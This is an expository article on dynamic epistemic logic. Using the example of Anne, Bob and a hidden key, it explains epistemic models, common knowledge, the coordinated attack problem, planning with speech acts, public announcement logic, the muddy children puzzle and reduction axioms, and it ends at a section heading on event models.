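# Public announcements in dynamic epistemic logic and how they let agents know that a shared plan will work

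## How knowledge and common knowledge are modelled

Dynamic epistemic logic studies what several agents know, including what they know about each other, and how events change that knowledge. It grew out of epistemic logic, which describes knowledge at a single moment. The modern form of epistemic logic goes back to work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The simplest event in the dynamic theory is a public announcement, in which someone says something true, everyone hears it, and everyone knows that everyone has heard it. Researchers in logic and robotics use the theory, among other things, to work out when agents with a common goal can act together without agreeing on a plan beforehand.

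*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Bob wants to borrow his friend Anne's flat while she is on holiday, and she is happy to lend it, so they both want him to be able to get in. Anne puts her key under the door mat and leaves. Bob arrives, but nobody has told him where the key is. The plan "Bob takes the key from under the mat and opens the door" would work, but Bob cannot know that, so Anne cannot count on him to carry it out.

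### The two-world model

A model of this situation has to record where the key is and what Anne and Bob can each rule out, and two possibilities are enough to do this.

```
w: key under the mat  ------ Bob ------  v: key not under the mat
   (actual)
```

Here w and v are each a *world*, meaning one complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell. The line marked "Bob" means that Bob cannot tell w and v apart, because everything he has seen and heard fits both. There is no line for Anne because she knows what she did with the key. Each world is also trivially indistinguishable from itself for both agents, but diagrams leave out the loops that would show this.

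An *epistemic model* consists of a set W of worlds, an *indistinguishability relation* ∼ᵢ for each agent i, and a list of the basic facts true at each world. In the story's model M, W contains w and v. Bob's relation connects each world to itself and to the other, while Anne's connects each world only to itself. The only basic fact, m, is "the key is under the mat", which is true at w and false at v. A model together with its actual world is a *state*, so the story begins in the state (M, w).

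For a single agent, a list of the situations they consider possible would mostly suffice. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, starts with such a list. A father has to collect his daughter's birthday present from one of two post offices and does not know which, so his list holds two situations. An all-seeing observer could verify that the present is at the second office, but the father could not. Bolander then adds that the father wants his daughter not to find out. This goal concerns her knowledge, which a list of what the father thinks possible cannot represent. With one relation per agent, the model can represent what each person would consider possible in every world, including worlds that the other person merely cannot exclude.

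Agent i *knows* φ at a world, written K_i φ, when φ is true at every world that i cannot tell apart from that one. Anne can tell w apart from every other world, and m is true at w, so K_Anne m holds there and she knows that the key is under the mat. Bob cannot tell w apart from v, where m is false, so he does not know m at w, even though it is true there. Reaching under the mat yields the key in exactly those worlds where m is true, so Bob must know m to know that the plan will work.

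Knowledge can also be about knowledge, and such formulas are evaluated from the inside out. For example, K_Anne ¬K_Bob m means "Anne knows that Bob does not know that the key is under the mat". The inner part, ¬K_Bob m, is true at w, as just calculated. Anne considers only w possible, so the whole formula is true, and she can see that her plan has a gap.

Anne knows m at w and ¬m at v, so at both worlds she knows one or the other. Bob therefore knows that Anne knows *whether* the key is under the mat, written K_Bob (K_Anne m ∨ K_Anne ¬m). He does not know *that* she knows it is there, because at v she knows it is not.

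### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

*Shared knowledge*, written E φ, means that every agent knows φ. With two agents, E m is short for K_Anne m ∧ K_Bob m. At w, Anne knows m but Bob does not, so the location of the key is not shared knowledge.

Suppose now that Anne had sent Bob an e-mail about the key. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, use an e-mail about a dinner date to make the same point. Bob reads the message, but Anne has no sign that he has. The state now needs three worlds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) contains a model of exactly this shape:

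```
w1: key there, mail read  -- Anne --  w2: key there, mail unread  -- Bob --  w3: no key, no mail
    (actual)
```

At w1 Bob considers only w1 possible, so he knows m. Anne considers w1 and w2 possible, and m is true at both, so she knows m too. E m is therefore true at w1. However, Anne does not know that Bob knows m. At w2 Bob has not read the mail and cannot exclude w3, where there is no key, so K_Bob m is false at w2. Since Anne cannot exclude w2, K_Anne K_Bob m is false at w1. Everyone knows where the key is, but not everyone knows that everyone knows it, which in symbols is E m ∧ ¬E E m.

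The key is in the same place in worlds w1 and w2, which differ only in what Bob knows about it. If they were merged, the resulting world would have Bob's line to w3, and Bob would lose the knowledge he got from the mail. A model may therefore need several worlds in which the key is in the same place.

*Common knowledge* of φ, written C φ, means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, define it as the infinite conjunction of E φ, E E φ, E E E φ and so on, where E φ means that everyone knows φ. Each extra E extends the evaluation by one link in the diagram, along any agent's line. C φ is therefore true at a world when φ is true at every world that can be reached from it by a chain of links, whatever the chain's length and whichever agents' lines it uses. In a finite diagram, this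 means checking only finitely many worlds.

In the e-mail model, C m is false because Anne's link from w1 to w2 and then Bob's link from w2 to w3 lead to a world without a key. C m is also false in the original two-world model, since Bob's link leads from w to v. However, C ¬K_Bob m is true at w in that model, because the worlds reachable from w are w and v, and Bob does not know m at either of them. Anne and Bob therefore have common knowledge that Bob does not know m.

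Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that no formula whose only epistemic operators are K_Anne and K_Bob can replace C. Suppose Anne's and Bob's lines alternately connect a long row of worlds, with the key under the mat in every one. A second row is identical except that the key is missing in its last world. The location of the key is common knowledge at the start of the first row but not at the start of the second. If a formula nests the K operators at most d deep, its truth value at the first world depends only on worlds within d links of it. When the rows are longer than that, the formula has the same truth value at the start of both, so it cannot be equivalent to C m. The same argument rules out any deeper formula, using longer rows. Any logic that is to handle common knowledge in general therefore needs C as an operator of its own.

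### What the models idealise

Indistinguishability in these models is an *equivalence relation*. It is reflexive (each world is indistinguishable from itself), symmetric (if w looks like v, then v looks like w) and transitive (if w looks like v and v looks like u, then w looks like u). The relation divides the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot distinguish between worlds in the same group. Bob has one group containing w and v, and Anne has two groups of one world each.

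Three principles about knowledge follow:

- What an agent knows is true. The actual world belongs to the agent's own group, and whatever the agent knows holds throughout that group.
- An agent who knows something knows that she knows it. Whether she knows φ depends only on her group, so the answer is the same at every world she considers possible.
- An agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it, for the same reason.

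Almost all philosophers accept the principle that knowledge is true, but they dispute the other two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Timothy Williamson rejects the principle that an agent who knows something also knows that she knows it. He argues that knowledge from slightly inexact observation needs a margin for error, and that the margin can be enough for her to know something but too small for her to know that she knows it. Hintikka accepted this principle but rejected the one that an agent who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't. He held that an agent may consider possible a situation in which she has learned something more, and that in that situation she would no longer consider her present, less informed one possible. The relation between situations is then not symmetric.

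Much of this dispute depends on what "know" means. Fagin and colleagues count two situations as indistinguishable to an agent when her internal state, the record of all the information she has, is the same in both. Sameness is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so all three principles hold under this definition. The definition suits a question like Bob's, which is whether the information he has received is enough to determine where the key is. It is less suited to describing what a distracted or self-doubting person would claim to know.

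A harder idealisation concerns reasoning. Suppose Bob knows φ, and ψ follows logically from φ. Then ψ is true wherever φ is, including every world in Bob's group, so Bob knows ψ. Agents in these models know every logical consequence of what they know, and every logical truth. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. Hintikka objected to it in 1962 because a person may fail to see that one statement entails another, particularly if both are complicated. One later repair adds "impossible" worlds, which contain contradictions that a limited reasoner has not noticed. Another, awareness logic, counts an agent as explicitly knowing only those consequences she is also aware of. The problem remains open, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) still describes the task as balancing how far a system idealises its agents against what they can actually infer.

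In the example of the key, Bob needs only one short inference once he knows that the key is under the mat. Other plans depend on long chains of reasoning such as "she would have acted by now if she had known". A real partner may have all the information for such a chain and never draw the conclusion, but he still counts as knowing it in the model.

Common knowledge takes this further, since it requires everyone to reason perfectly, including about each other. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts some of the arguments that ordinary people never have it. It proposes that common knowledge belongs to ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind, and that theories about them do not predict what we will do. On that view, a theorem about Anne and Bob shows what their information would support if they reasoned perfectly. Only observation can show how real people behave.

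The modeller's choice of worlds implicitly gives the agents some knowledge. Anything true at every world of a model is common knowledge there, because no chain of links can lead outside the model. The two-world diagram makes it common knowledge that Anne knows whether the key is under the mat. If Bob suspects that she has forgotten where she put it, the diagram misrepresents what he knows and needs more worlds. The model also cannot represent what the agents know about a basic fact that the modeller left off the list.

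The models in this section represent knowledge, but real agents often have only beliefs, which can be false. If Bob were wrongly convinced that there is no key, his only arrow from w would lead to v, so his relation would no longer be reflexive. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that uncertain sensors and actions often leave agents in this position. It also reports that using a single model for all agents, together with the dynamic logic built on it, is still close to standard in planning research. This approach is attractive because a planner can efficiently predict the result of a series of actions by updating one initial model, action by action.

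In the key story, the smallest useful update would be a sentence spoken aloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an everyday example of its effect. Every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one says openly, "Peter told me he will be late again." Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but his lateness is now common knowledge. It remains to explain how a public statement changes a model of worlds and links, and when the changed model lets a partner such as Bob know, before he acts, that the plan will succeed.

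## 1969 to 1990: why some joint actions need common knowledge

Two decades before logicians first treated announcements as operations on models, the philosopher David Lewis asked what people must know about each other to coordinate. One example in his 1969 book *Convention* is a telephone call that is cut off. Both speakers want to go on talking, but if both ring back, each finds the line busy, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. Whether one of them should ring depends on what she expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what he expects of her. Following a convention solves the problem, for instance that the original caller rings back. Lewis held that a regularity is a convention only if it is common knowledge in the group that people conform to it. Fagin and colleagues give traffic lights as an example, since drivers presumably have common knowledge that green means "go" and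 red means "stop".

Halpern and Moses proved that a particular action is impossible without common knowledge, which Lewis had not done. Their paper, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990, first presented in 1984), gave the proof for a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray had posed in 1978. Such problems arise in computer science because machines have to coordinate over unreliable lines.

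### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him. General A can send General B a messenger, who takes an hour to arrive and may get lost or be captured. On this night, the messenger gets through every time. The problem is to work out how long the generals need to arrange an attack.

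They never manage it, and the diagrams of worlds from the previous section help to explain why. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, draw the generals' situation in this way. Let d be the fact that A means to attack at dawn. The actual world is on the left of each row:

```
No message yet:
  d -- B -- not d

A's message has arrived:
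  d, message arrived -- A -- d, message lost -- B -- not d

B's reply has arrived too:
  d, reply arrived -- B -- d, reply lost -- A -- d, message lost -- B -- not d
```

After the first delivery, B knows d but A does not know that he does, so the model has the same shape as the one for Anne's e-mail. When B's reply arrives, A learns that B knows d, but B cannot be sure that the reply arrived, so he does not know that A knows that B knows d.

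Each further delivery also adds one world and one link to the row, because the sender cannot tell delivery from loss. After n deliveries, the actual world is n + 1 links from the world where d is false. The formula Eⁿ d, which has n E's in a row before d, is true because it concerns only worlds up to n links away, while Eⁿ⁺¹ d is false. Each delivery thus adds exactly one level of nested knowledge. After any finite number of deliveries, a chain of links still leads to a world where d is false, so C d is never true.

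No cleverer exchange of messages would help either. Suppose that some protocol, a rule for what each general does in every situation, lets them attack after k + 1 deliveries. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had not. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other would then attack too, without having received the message. So k deliveries would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes the messages one by one until the generals attack with none delivered, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack.

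Yemini and Cohen had already proved this in 1979 by comparing scenarios, without mentioning knowledge. They complained that such proofs were cumbersome because proper formal tools were missing. Halpern and Moses treated a description of what each agent considers possible as the missing tool, and used it to show that the generals lack common knowledge.

### Why the generals need common knowledge

In Halpern and Moses's model, a world is a *point*, meaning a run (one possible course of events) at one moment in time. A general's history consists of his initial state, the messages he has sent and received, and his clock readings. He cannot tell two points apart if his history is the same at both. His history also determines what he does, so he acts the same way at points he cannot tell apart.

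They prove that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. If both attack at some point, A also attacks at every point it cannot tell apart from that one, and because the protocol is correct, so does B. This means both attack at every point A considers possible, so A knows they are attacking. The same argument applies to B. Every chain of links from a point where both attack therefore leads to another such point, which makes the attack common knowledge.

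Halpern and Moses then prove that an unreliable messenger cannot produce this common knowledge. They call communication "not guaranteed" if it is always possible that no more messages will arrive, and if an agent who receives nothing must consider it possible that none of her own messages arrived. In such a system, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge then had no message arrived.

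The proof relies on the fact that if φ is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is. So if φ is common knowledge at one point, it is also common knowledge at every point where at least one member has the same history. The sender of the last message that arrived has the same history in a run where that message was lost, so the same facts are common knowledge in both runs. Removing the messages one at a time leads to the run in which no message arrives. The generals do not attack in that run, so it cannot be common knowledge there that they are attacking. Therefore it is not common knowledge in any run, and they never attack.

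The theorem still allows some new common knowledge. If everyone can see one shared clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Not every joint task needs common knowledge, either. The muddy children puzzle, which the next section describes, needs only a finite number of levels, though no finite number is enough for the generals.

Halpern and Moses show that even if the generals need not attack at the same time, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. A protocol can make this very likely, though. If A attacks regardless and sends three messengers, each with an independent 90% chance of getting through, B has a 99.9% chance of hearing the plan. The impossibility therefore matters most to agents who, like these generals, refuse to act without certainty.

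### Events that everyone observes at once

Reliable delivery does not produce common knowledge if its timing is uncertain. Halpern and Moses consider a sender and a receiver who have common knowledge that any message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. The sender sends a message that does not mention the time. After ε seconds, she knows that he has it. He cannot rule out that it arrived at once, so he has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to know that she knows this. She cannot rule out that it took ε seconds to reach him, so she has to wait until 2ε seconds after sending it to know that he knows that she knows. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another ε seconds, so they never reach common knowledge that he has the message, even if ε is a nanosecond.

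If messages always took exactly ε seconds, the fact that a message was sent would become common knowledge after ε seconds. The same happens if sender and receiver share a clock and the message states when it was sent. In both cases they can become certain at the same moment. Common knowledge requires this, because nobody can know that φ is common knowledge while someone else does not yet know it.

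Fagin and colleagues prove the converse. Suppose that whenever one agent observes an event, all of them observe it at that moment. Once they have observed it, then at every point an agent cannot tell apart from the present one, she has also observed the event, and so has everyone else. No chain of such links leads to a point without the event, so the event is common knowledge. If the event is a truthful statement that φ, it is also common knowledge that φ was true when the speaker made it. Telling each listener privately would give them the same fact but not this common knowledge.

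Taken literally, even a spoken sentence fails the condition, because listeners hear and understand it at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, people cannot gain common knowledge of any new fact, although they evidently make agreements and keep them. Fagin and colleagues offer two ways out of this paradox:

- **A coarser model of time.** Suppose each listener takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to process a sentence. A model in which they all hear it in one step is adequate if they meet the requirements of their task in the finer model too. It would not be adequate if they also had to answer at exactly the same instant.
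- **A weaker form of coordination.** If messages always arrive within ε seconds, A can send the word "attack" and attack at once, and B can attack when he receives it. The two attacks are then at most ε seconds apart. This requires only *ε-common knowledge*, in which everyone comes to know the fact, and that this situation holds, within the same interval of ε seconds.

The logic of public announcements uses the coarser model, in which an announcement is a single step for everyone. That is reasonable for Anne and Bob, who need to know where the key is but don't need to act at exactly the same time.

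### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, identified the core of the argument about the generals as the *Knowledge of Preconditions principle*: if φ is a necessary condition for agent i to perform an action, then i's knowing φ (K_i φ) is also a necessary condition. The argument does not depend on a battle, or even on two agents.

Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers in credit. One day it cannot reach the bank's computers, and it refuses Alice, who has plenty of money. Its specification mentions only her balance, but to follow it the machine must know that she is in credit before it pays her. Suppose it paid her without knowing this. Then she would not be in credit in some other situation that the machine could not tell apart from the actual one. Its internal state would be the same in both, so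 it would pay in that situation too and break the rule. The proof assumes that the agent's internal state completely determines whether it acts, which Moses calls a *conscious action*.

For simultaneous actions the principle can be applied repeatedly. Suppose A and B each act only if the other acts at the same moment, and A's action requires φ. B acts only when A does, so B's action also requires φ and, by the principle, K_B φ. A acts only when B does, so A's action requires K_B φ, and therefore K_A K_B φ. Repeating the argument yields every nested formula, and together these amount to common knowledge of φ. The theorem about the generals is the special case in which φ is the proposition that both are attacking. In another of Moses's examples, the members of a firing squad must fire together, and only after one of them has received the order. They need common knowledge that the order has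 arrived, and the earliest they can fire is when they have this common knowledge.

*Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2013) shows that agents need a generalised form of common knowledge when their actions must be a fixed time apart, even if they don't act at the same instant. This form specifies when each agent has the knowledge. Agents who only have to take turns need just a finite nesting of knowledge.

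What the principle requires Bob to know depends on the action. He can take the key from under the mat only if it is there, so if what he has seen and heard determines whether he takes it, he must know that it is there when he takes it. He can look under the mat without knowing whether the key is there. The principle also gives only a necessary condition. It does not show how Anne can give Bob the knowledge he needs, or whether a phone call would be enough.

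### Speaking as a step in a plan

Researchers in artificial intelligence were meanwhile approaching the same problem through planning. Planning programs of the 1970s described each action as an *operator*, with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. To reach a goal, a program could search backwards for an operator with the right effect, then for others that would establish its preconditions. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle had argued that speaking is a way of acting. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) combined the two ideas by defining operators for requesting and informing.

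Suppose a system S wants John to leave the room. John can do this by moving, but he has to want to move. In Cohen and Perrault's account, he will want to if he believes that he can and that S wants him to. A request gives him the second belief, so S plans to ask him. If S believed that John already wanted to leave, it would say nothing. Cohen and Perrault admit that their account trivialises what it takes to make someone want something.

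Informing works similarly. Its precondition is that the planner believes the statement is true. Its effect is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. A separate step, CONVINCE, leads the hearer to believe it too, so a hearer can refuse to be convinced. However, CONVINCE requires only that one person believes that the other believes the statement. Cohen and Perrault point out the bizarre result that a liar who has convinced his victim can then be convinced by the victim's belief.

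Their test case was a request to pass on a request, in which S says to John: "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is." In the first version of the operators, a speaker could make a request only if she believed that the hearer could do what she asked. John could therefore ask Tom only if he believed that Tom knew where the key was, and S could not plan the request without already knowing that John believed this. This condition is too strict, since people pass requests through strangers. Cohen and Perrault therefore removed the speaker's beliefs from the preconditions of REQUEST. They added that a hearer normally learns from a request that the speaker thinks its preconditions hold, so John can learn from S's request that Tom knows where the key is.

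The message can still fail at the last step, because Tom may come to believe that he is supposed to know where the key is without learning where it is. S then needs another step, such as asking John to tell Tom that the key is in the closet.

This example depends on the difference between knowing that the key is somewhere and knowing where it is. Robert Moore made that difference central in his 1979 doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action*. Everyone knows that dialling the right combination opens a safe, but only someone who knows the combination can open it that way. An agent knows the combination if it is the same in every world she considers possible. Moore's condition for a two-step plan is that the agent knows how to do the first step and knows that after doing it she will know how to do the second. An agent who knows that the combination is written on a piece of paper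 can therefore plan to read it and then open the safe, even if she doesn't know the combination when she starts.

Moore's condition concerned an agent who carries out the whole plan herself. *Multiple-Agent Planning Systems* (Konolige and Nilsson, 1980) described a planner for a world where other agents also have goals and make plans. Each agent has to represent what the others believe and predict what they may do. In 1987 Leora Morgenstern asked what an agent must know to hand over part of a plan, and answered roughly that the agent must be able to perform her own steps and to predict that the others will perform theirs at the right time. Anne's plan fails this test because she cannot predict that Bob will take a key he does not know about.

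Telling him would fix it, but neither tradition had a general way to calculate the result. Cohen and Perrault's planner would look up the effect they had written for INFORM, that Bob believes that Anne believes the key is under the mat. That entry does not cover whether Anne knows that he heard her, or what a bystander learns. They knew that face-to-face conversation involves mutual belief, the counterpart of common knowledge for beliefs, but their operator did not produce it. Halpern and Moses's framework represents all these levels, but to use it one has to set out every run in which Anne might or might not speak, then read off what each person knows at each point. Their language has no formula for "after Anne says this, Bob knows that". Such a formula needs a rule that takes any epistemic model and any true sentence, and returns the model that results when someone says the sentence aloud.

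## 1989 to 1998: public announcements become operations on models of knowledge

Such a rule appeared in 1989 in Plaza's *Logics of Public Communications*, a paper for the poster session of a symposium on intelligent systems. Plaza pictured someone making a statement in a conference room with every agent present. The statement's only effect on the model is to remove every world in which it is false. Plaza wanted to solve puzzles in which people draw conclusions from what others say they do or don't know. His definition became the starting point of what logicians now call *public announcement logic*.

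### Removing the worlds where the sentence is false

Given a model M and a sentence φ, the *restricted model* M|φ contains the worlds of M where φ is true. It keeps every agent's links between those worlds and the basic facts at each of them. The formula [φ]ψ is true at a world w of M if and only if φ is false at w or ψ is true at w in M|φ. Both φ and ψ may be about knowledge.

Suppose Bob phones Anne from the door and she says, "The key is under the mat." This sentence, m, is true at world w and false at world v, so the update removes v.

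```
before:  w: key under the mat  -- Bob --  v: key not under the mat
after:   w: key under the mat
```

Bob now considers only w possible, so he knows m. No chain of links leads out of w any more, so m is also common knowledge. In the original model, [m]K_Bob m and [m]C m are therefore true at w before Anne announces m. Since she considers only w possible, K_Anne [m]K_Bob m is also true, and she knows in advance that Bob would know m if she announced it. Cohen and Perrault's planner had to look up such an effect in the entry for INFORM, whereas here it follows from the model.

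At v, the formula [m]K_Bob m is trivially true because m is false there and nobody can truthfully announce it. Plaza's connective φ + ψ, which later authors write ⟨φ⟩ψ, avoids this because it means that φ is true and that ψ holds after φ is announced. Bob cannot exclude v, so at the start he knows [m]K_Bob m but not ⟨m⟩K_Bob m. He knows that he would learn the key is under the mat if someone truthfully announced it, but he does not know that anyone can.

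Questions can carry information too. van Benthem (2002), in *'One is a Lonely Number'*, imagines a Batavian soldier in ancient Rome who asks a passer-by whether this is the road to the Colosseum. His question normally reveals that he does not know the answer and thinks the Roman might. The starting model has the same shape as Anne and Bob's, with two worlds and one link for the soldier, and the answer "Yes" leaves one world. But in the model of the key, Bob's question would change nothing, since it is already common knowledge that he does not know where the key is and that Anne does. In general, an announcement removes a world that some chain of links connects to the actual one exactly when its content is not yet common knowledge.

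Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently developed a similar logic in a 1997 paper. They keep all the worlds and delete only the arrows that lead to worlds where φ is false. If φ is true at the actual world, the agents end up with the same knowledge as under Plaza's rule. *Appendix E* of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject compares the two definitions.

The definitions differ when the announced sentence is false. Suppose the key is not under the mat, so v is the actual world, and someone announces m anyway. Bob's arrow from v to itself disappears and his arrow to w stays, so he wrongly believes the key is there. Anne's only arrow from v, which led back to v, disappears too. She then considers no world possible, so she counts as believing every sentence, even a contradiction. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's rule can therefore describe a lie, but only one that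 everyone believes, including people who knew the sentence was false. A variant that Steiner proposed in 2006 leaves an agent's arrows unchanged if she already believes the announced sentence is false. Plaza's rule, which has become the usual one, avoids the issue by covering only true sentences.

### The muddy children

Three children have been playing outside, and children 1 and 2 have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you is dirty." He then asks whether any of them knows if she is dirty. The children all answer truthfully at the same time, and he repeats the question. Van Benthem presents the puzzle as a series of shrinking models.

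Each world is a string of three letters, one per child in numerical order, with D for dirty and C for clean. The actual world is DDC. A child cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in her own letter.

```
at the start:                      DDD  DDC  DCD  CDD  DCC  CDC  CCD  CCC
after the father's statement:      DDD  DDC  DCD  CDD  DCC  CDC  CCD
after "I do not know" from all:    DDD  DDC  DCD  CDD
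after 1 and 2 say that they know:       DDC
```

The father's statement removes only CCC, a world that no child thought possible. Each child already knew that at least one of them was dirty, since child 1 can see the mud on child 2, child 2 can see the mud on child 1, and child 3 can see both. However, child 1 could not exclude CDC, in which she is clean. In CDC, child 2 would see two clean faces and could not exclude CCC. So in DDC, child 1 did not know that child 2 knew that anyone was dirty. The father's statement turned this fact from shared knowledge into common knowledge.

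Without the father's announcement, the children would never find out whether they are dirty. In the model with eight worlds, every child has a link from every world to one where her own state is different, so nobody knows in any world whether she is dirty. This is common knowledge from the start, so the children could announce it any number of times without removing a world.

Once CCC is gone, child 1 has no link left at DCC. If she were the only dirty child, she would see two clean faces and conclude that the father meant her. The same holds for child 2 at CDC and child 3 at CCD. At DDC no child can tell whether they are dirty, so all three say that they do not know, and this removes the three worlds with one dirty child. Children 1 and 2 now have no links left at DDC, so they both know that they are dirty. Child 3 still cannot tell DDC from DDD. When children 1 and 2 say that they know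 and he says that he does not, only DDC fits, so he learns that he is clean. Children 1 and 2 spoke truly when they said "I do not know", but the statement stopped being true once everyone had heard it.

Child 1 can reason, "If I were clean, child 2 would have seen no mud and known at once that she was dirty." For this, child 1 needs to know that child 2 knows that someone is dirty, which is second-level knowledge. With k dirty children, k levels are enough.

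It matters that the father speaks before the children do. If he had said, "At least one of you is dirty, and none of you knows whether she is," seven worlds would remain, because before he speaks both halves are true in every world except CCC. When he announces only the first half and the children then announce the second, four worlds remain. Plaza proved the general rule that announcing φ and then ψ has the same effect as one announcement that φ is true and that ψ will be true once φ has become public.

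The order in which the children speak also matters. In Plaza's version they take turns after the father's statement. Child 1 says that she does not know, which removes DCC. Child 2 says that she does not know, which removes CDC and DDC. Child 3 is dirty in all four remaining worlds, so he knows he is dirty whatever he sees. Plaza writes the whole dialogue as one formula and tests it in each of the eight worlds, instead of fixing one as the actual world. An outsider who has seen no faces can therefore conclude that child 3 must be dirty.

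Plaza used a computer for a harder puzzle. Someone chooses two whole numbers greater than 1 and tells their sum to Mr. Sum and their product to Mr. Product. Mr. Product says that he does not know the numbers, and Mr. Sum replies that he already knew that. Mr. Product then says that he now knows the numbers, and Mr. Sum says that he does too. Plaza's program searched the pairs of numbers up to 100 and found four for which this conversation could take place: 4 and 13, 4 and 61, 16 and 73, and 64 and 73.

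### Reduction axioms

Drawing models becomes laborious when there are many worlds, and it settles a question for one model at a time. Plaza therefore also gave equivalences that hold in every model. In today's notation, the main ones are:

- [φ]p ↔ (φ → p), where p is a basic fact
- [φ]¬ψ ↔ (φ → ¬[φ]ψ)
- [φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([φ]ψ ∧ [φ]χ)
- [φ]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [φ]ψ)

Logicians call these *reduction axioms*. The equivalence for basic facts holds because an announcement doesn't change them, such as where a key is or whether a face is clean. The most important equivalence, the one for knowledge, means that agent i will know ψ after a true announcement of φ exactly when she already knows that ψ will hold once φ is public.

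It follows from the definition of [φ]ψ. Take any world w.

1. If φ is false at w, both sides are true, because each is conditional on φ.
2. If φ is true at w, the left side requires K_i ψ at w in M|φ. This means that ψ is true in M|φ at every world v that i cannot tell apart from w and where φ is true.
3. The right side requires [φ]ψ to be true at every world v of M that i cannot tell apart from w. Where φ is false, [φ]ψ is true automatically. Where φ is true, it requires ψ to be true at v in M|φ.
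4. Both sides therefore make the same demand of the same worlds.

The condition φ on the right is necessary. At v, where there is no key, [m]K_Bob ¬m is true because nobody can truthfully announce m. But K_Bob [m]¬m is false there because Bob cannot exclude w, where the key would still be under the mat after the announcement.

In the equivalence for basic facts, p can stand only for a basic fact, because an announcement changes what people know but leaves basic facts alone. If K_Bob m replaces p, the equivalence fails at w, where [m]K_Bob m is true because Bob would learn m from the announcement, but m → K_Bob m is false because he does not know m yet. In most logics, a valid formula stays valid when any sentence replaces one of its letters, but this does not hold in public announcement logic.

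Used from left to right, the equivalences push an announcement inward past negations, conjunctions and knowledge operators until it reaches a basic fact, where it vanishes. Take the formula for Anne's phone call:

```
[m]K_Bob m
m → K_Bob [m]m
m → K_Bob (m → m)
```

The last line is true in every model, because m → m is a logical truth and Bob therefore knows it. So Bob would learn from the announcement where the key is, whatever he knew before. When announcements are nested, the procedure starts with the innermost. Plaza concluded that every formula with announcements has an equivalent without them, as long as the language lacks an operator for common knowledge. Adding the reduction axioms to the known axioms for knowledge is therefore enough to prove every valid formula, and a computer can decide which formulas are valid.

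One reason to use the operator [φ] is that eliminating it can make formulas exponentially longer. A theorem of Lutz (2006), reported in the appendix, shows that there is a series of formulas with announcements whose length grows in proportion to n, while their shortest equivalents without announcements have at least 2ⁿ symbols. French and colleagues later extended the theorem to models whose links are equivalence relations.

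Lutz also showed that a computer can avoid this increase in length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), deciding whether a formula with announcements is true in some state is PSPACE-complete when there are several agents. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The problem is also PSPACE-complete without announcements, so the shorter notation does not make it harder in this respect. Checking a formula in a given model takes only polynomial time.

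The elimination breaks down once the language contains C. One might expect [φ]C ψ to be equivalent to φ → C [φ]ψ, by analogy with the equivalence for K. A model with three worlds refutes this:

```
u1: p and q  -- Anne --  u2: q but not p  -- Bob --  u3: p but not q
```

Announcing p removes u2. This leaves u1 with no links to other worlds, so q is common knowledge there after the announcement. In the original model, however, a chain leads from u1 through u2 to u3, where [p]q is false, so C [p]q is false at u1. The results differ because C in the original model also follows chains through worlds that the announcement removes.

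Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, proved that some formulas with both announcements and common knowledge have no equivalent without announcements. Their proof needs only one agent, whose arrows run one way round a long ring of worlds. The fact q is true at one world of the ring, and p is true everywhere except at one world far from it. A second model adds a loop that leaves the q-world and returns to it without passing through a world where p is false. The starting world is just past the q-world, on the ring in the first model and on the extra loop in the second. In both models, arrows eventually lead from every world to every other. For any given formula without announcements, if the ring and the loop are long enough, the formula has the same truth value at both starting worlds. Announcing p removes the world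 where p is false and so cuts the ring. Arrows then no longer lead from the starting world to the q-world in the first model, but they still do in the second.

A stronger operator, *relativized common knowledge*, solves this problem. C(φ, ψ) means that ψ is true at the end of every chain that passes only through worlds where φ is true. [φ]C ψ is then equivalent to φ → C(φ, [φ]ψ), and every formula can again be rewritten without announcements. Van Eijck's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* gives the complete proof system, whose principles for C(φ, ψ) resemble those for repeating steps in a computer program.

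### Event models and the product update

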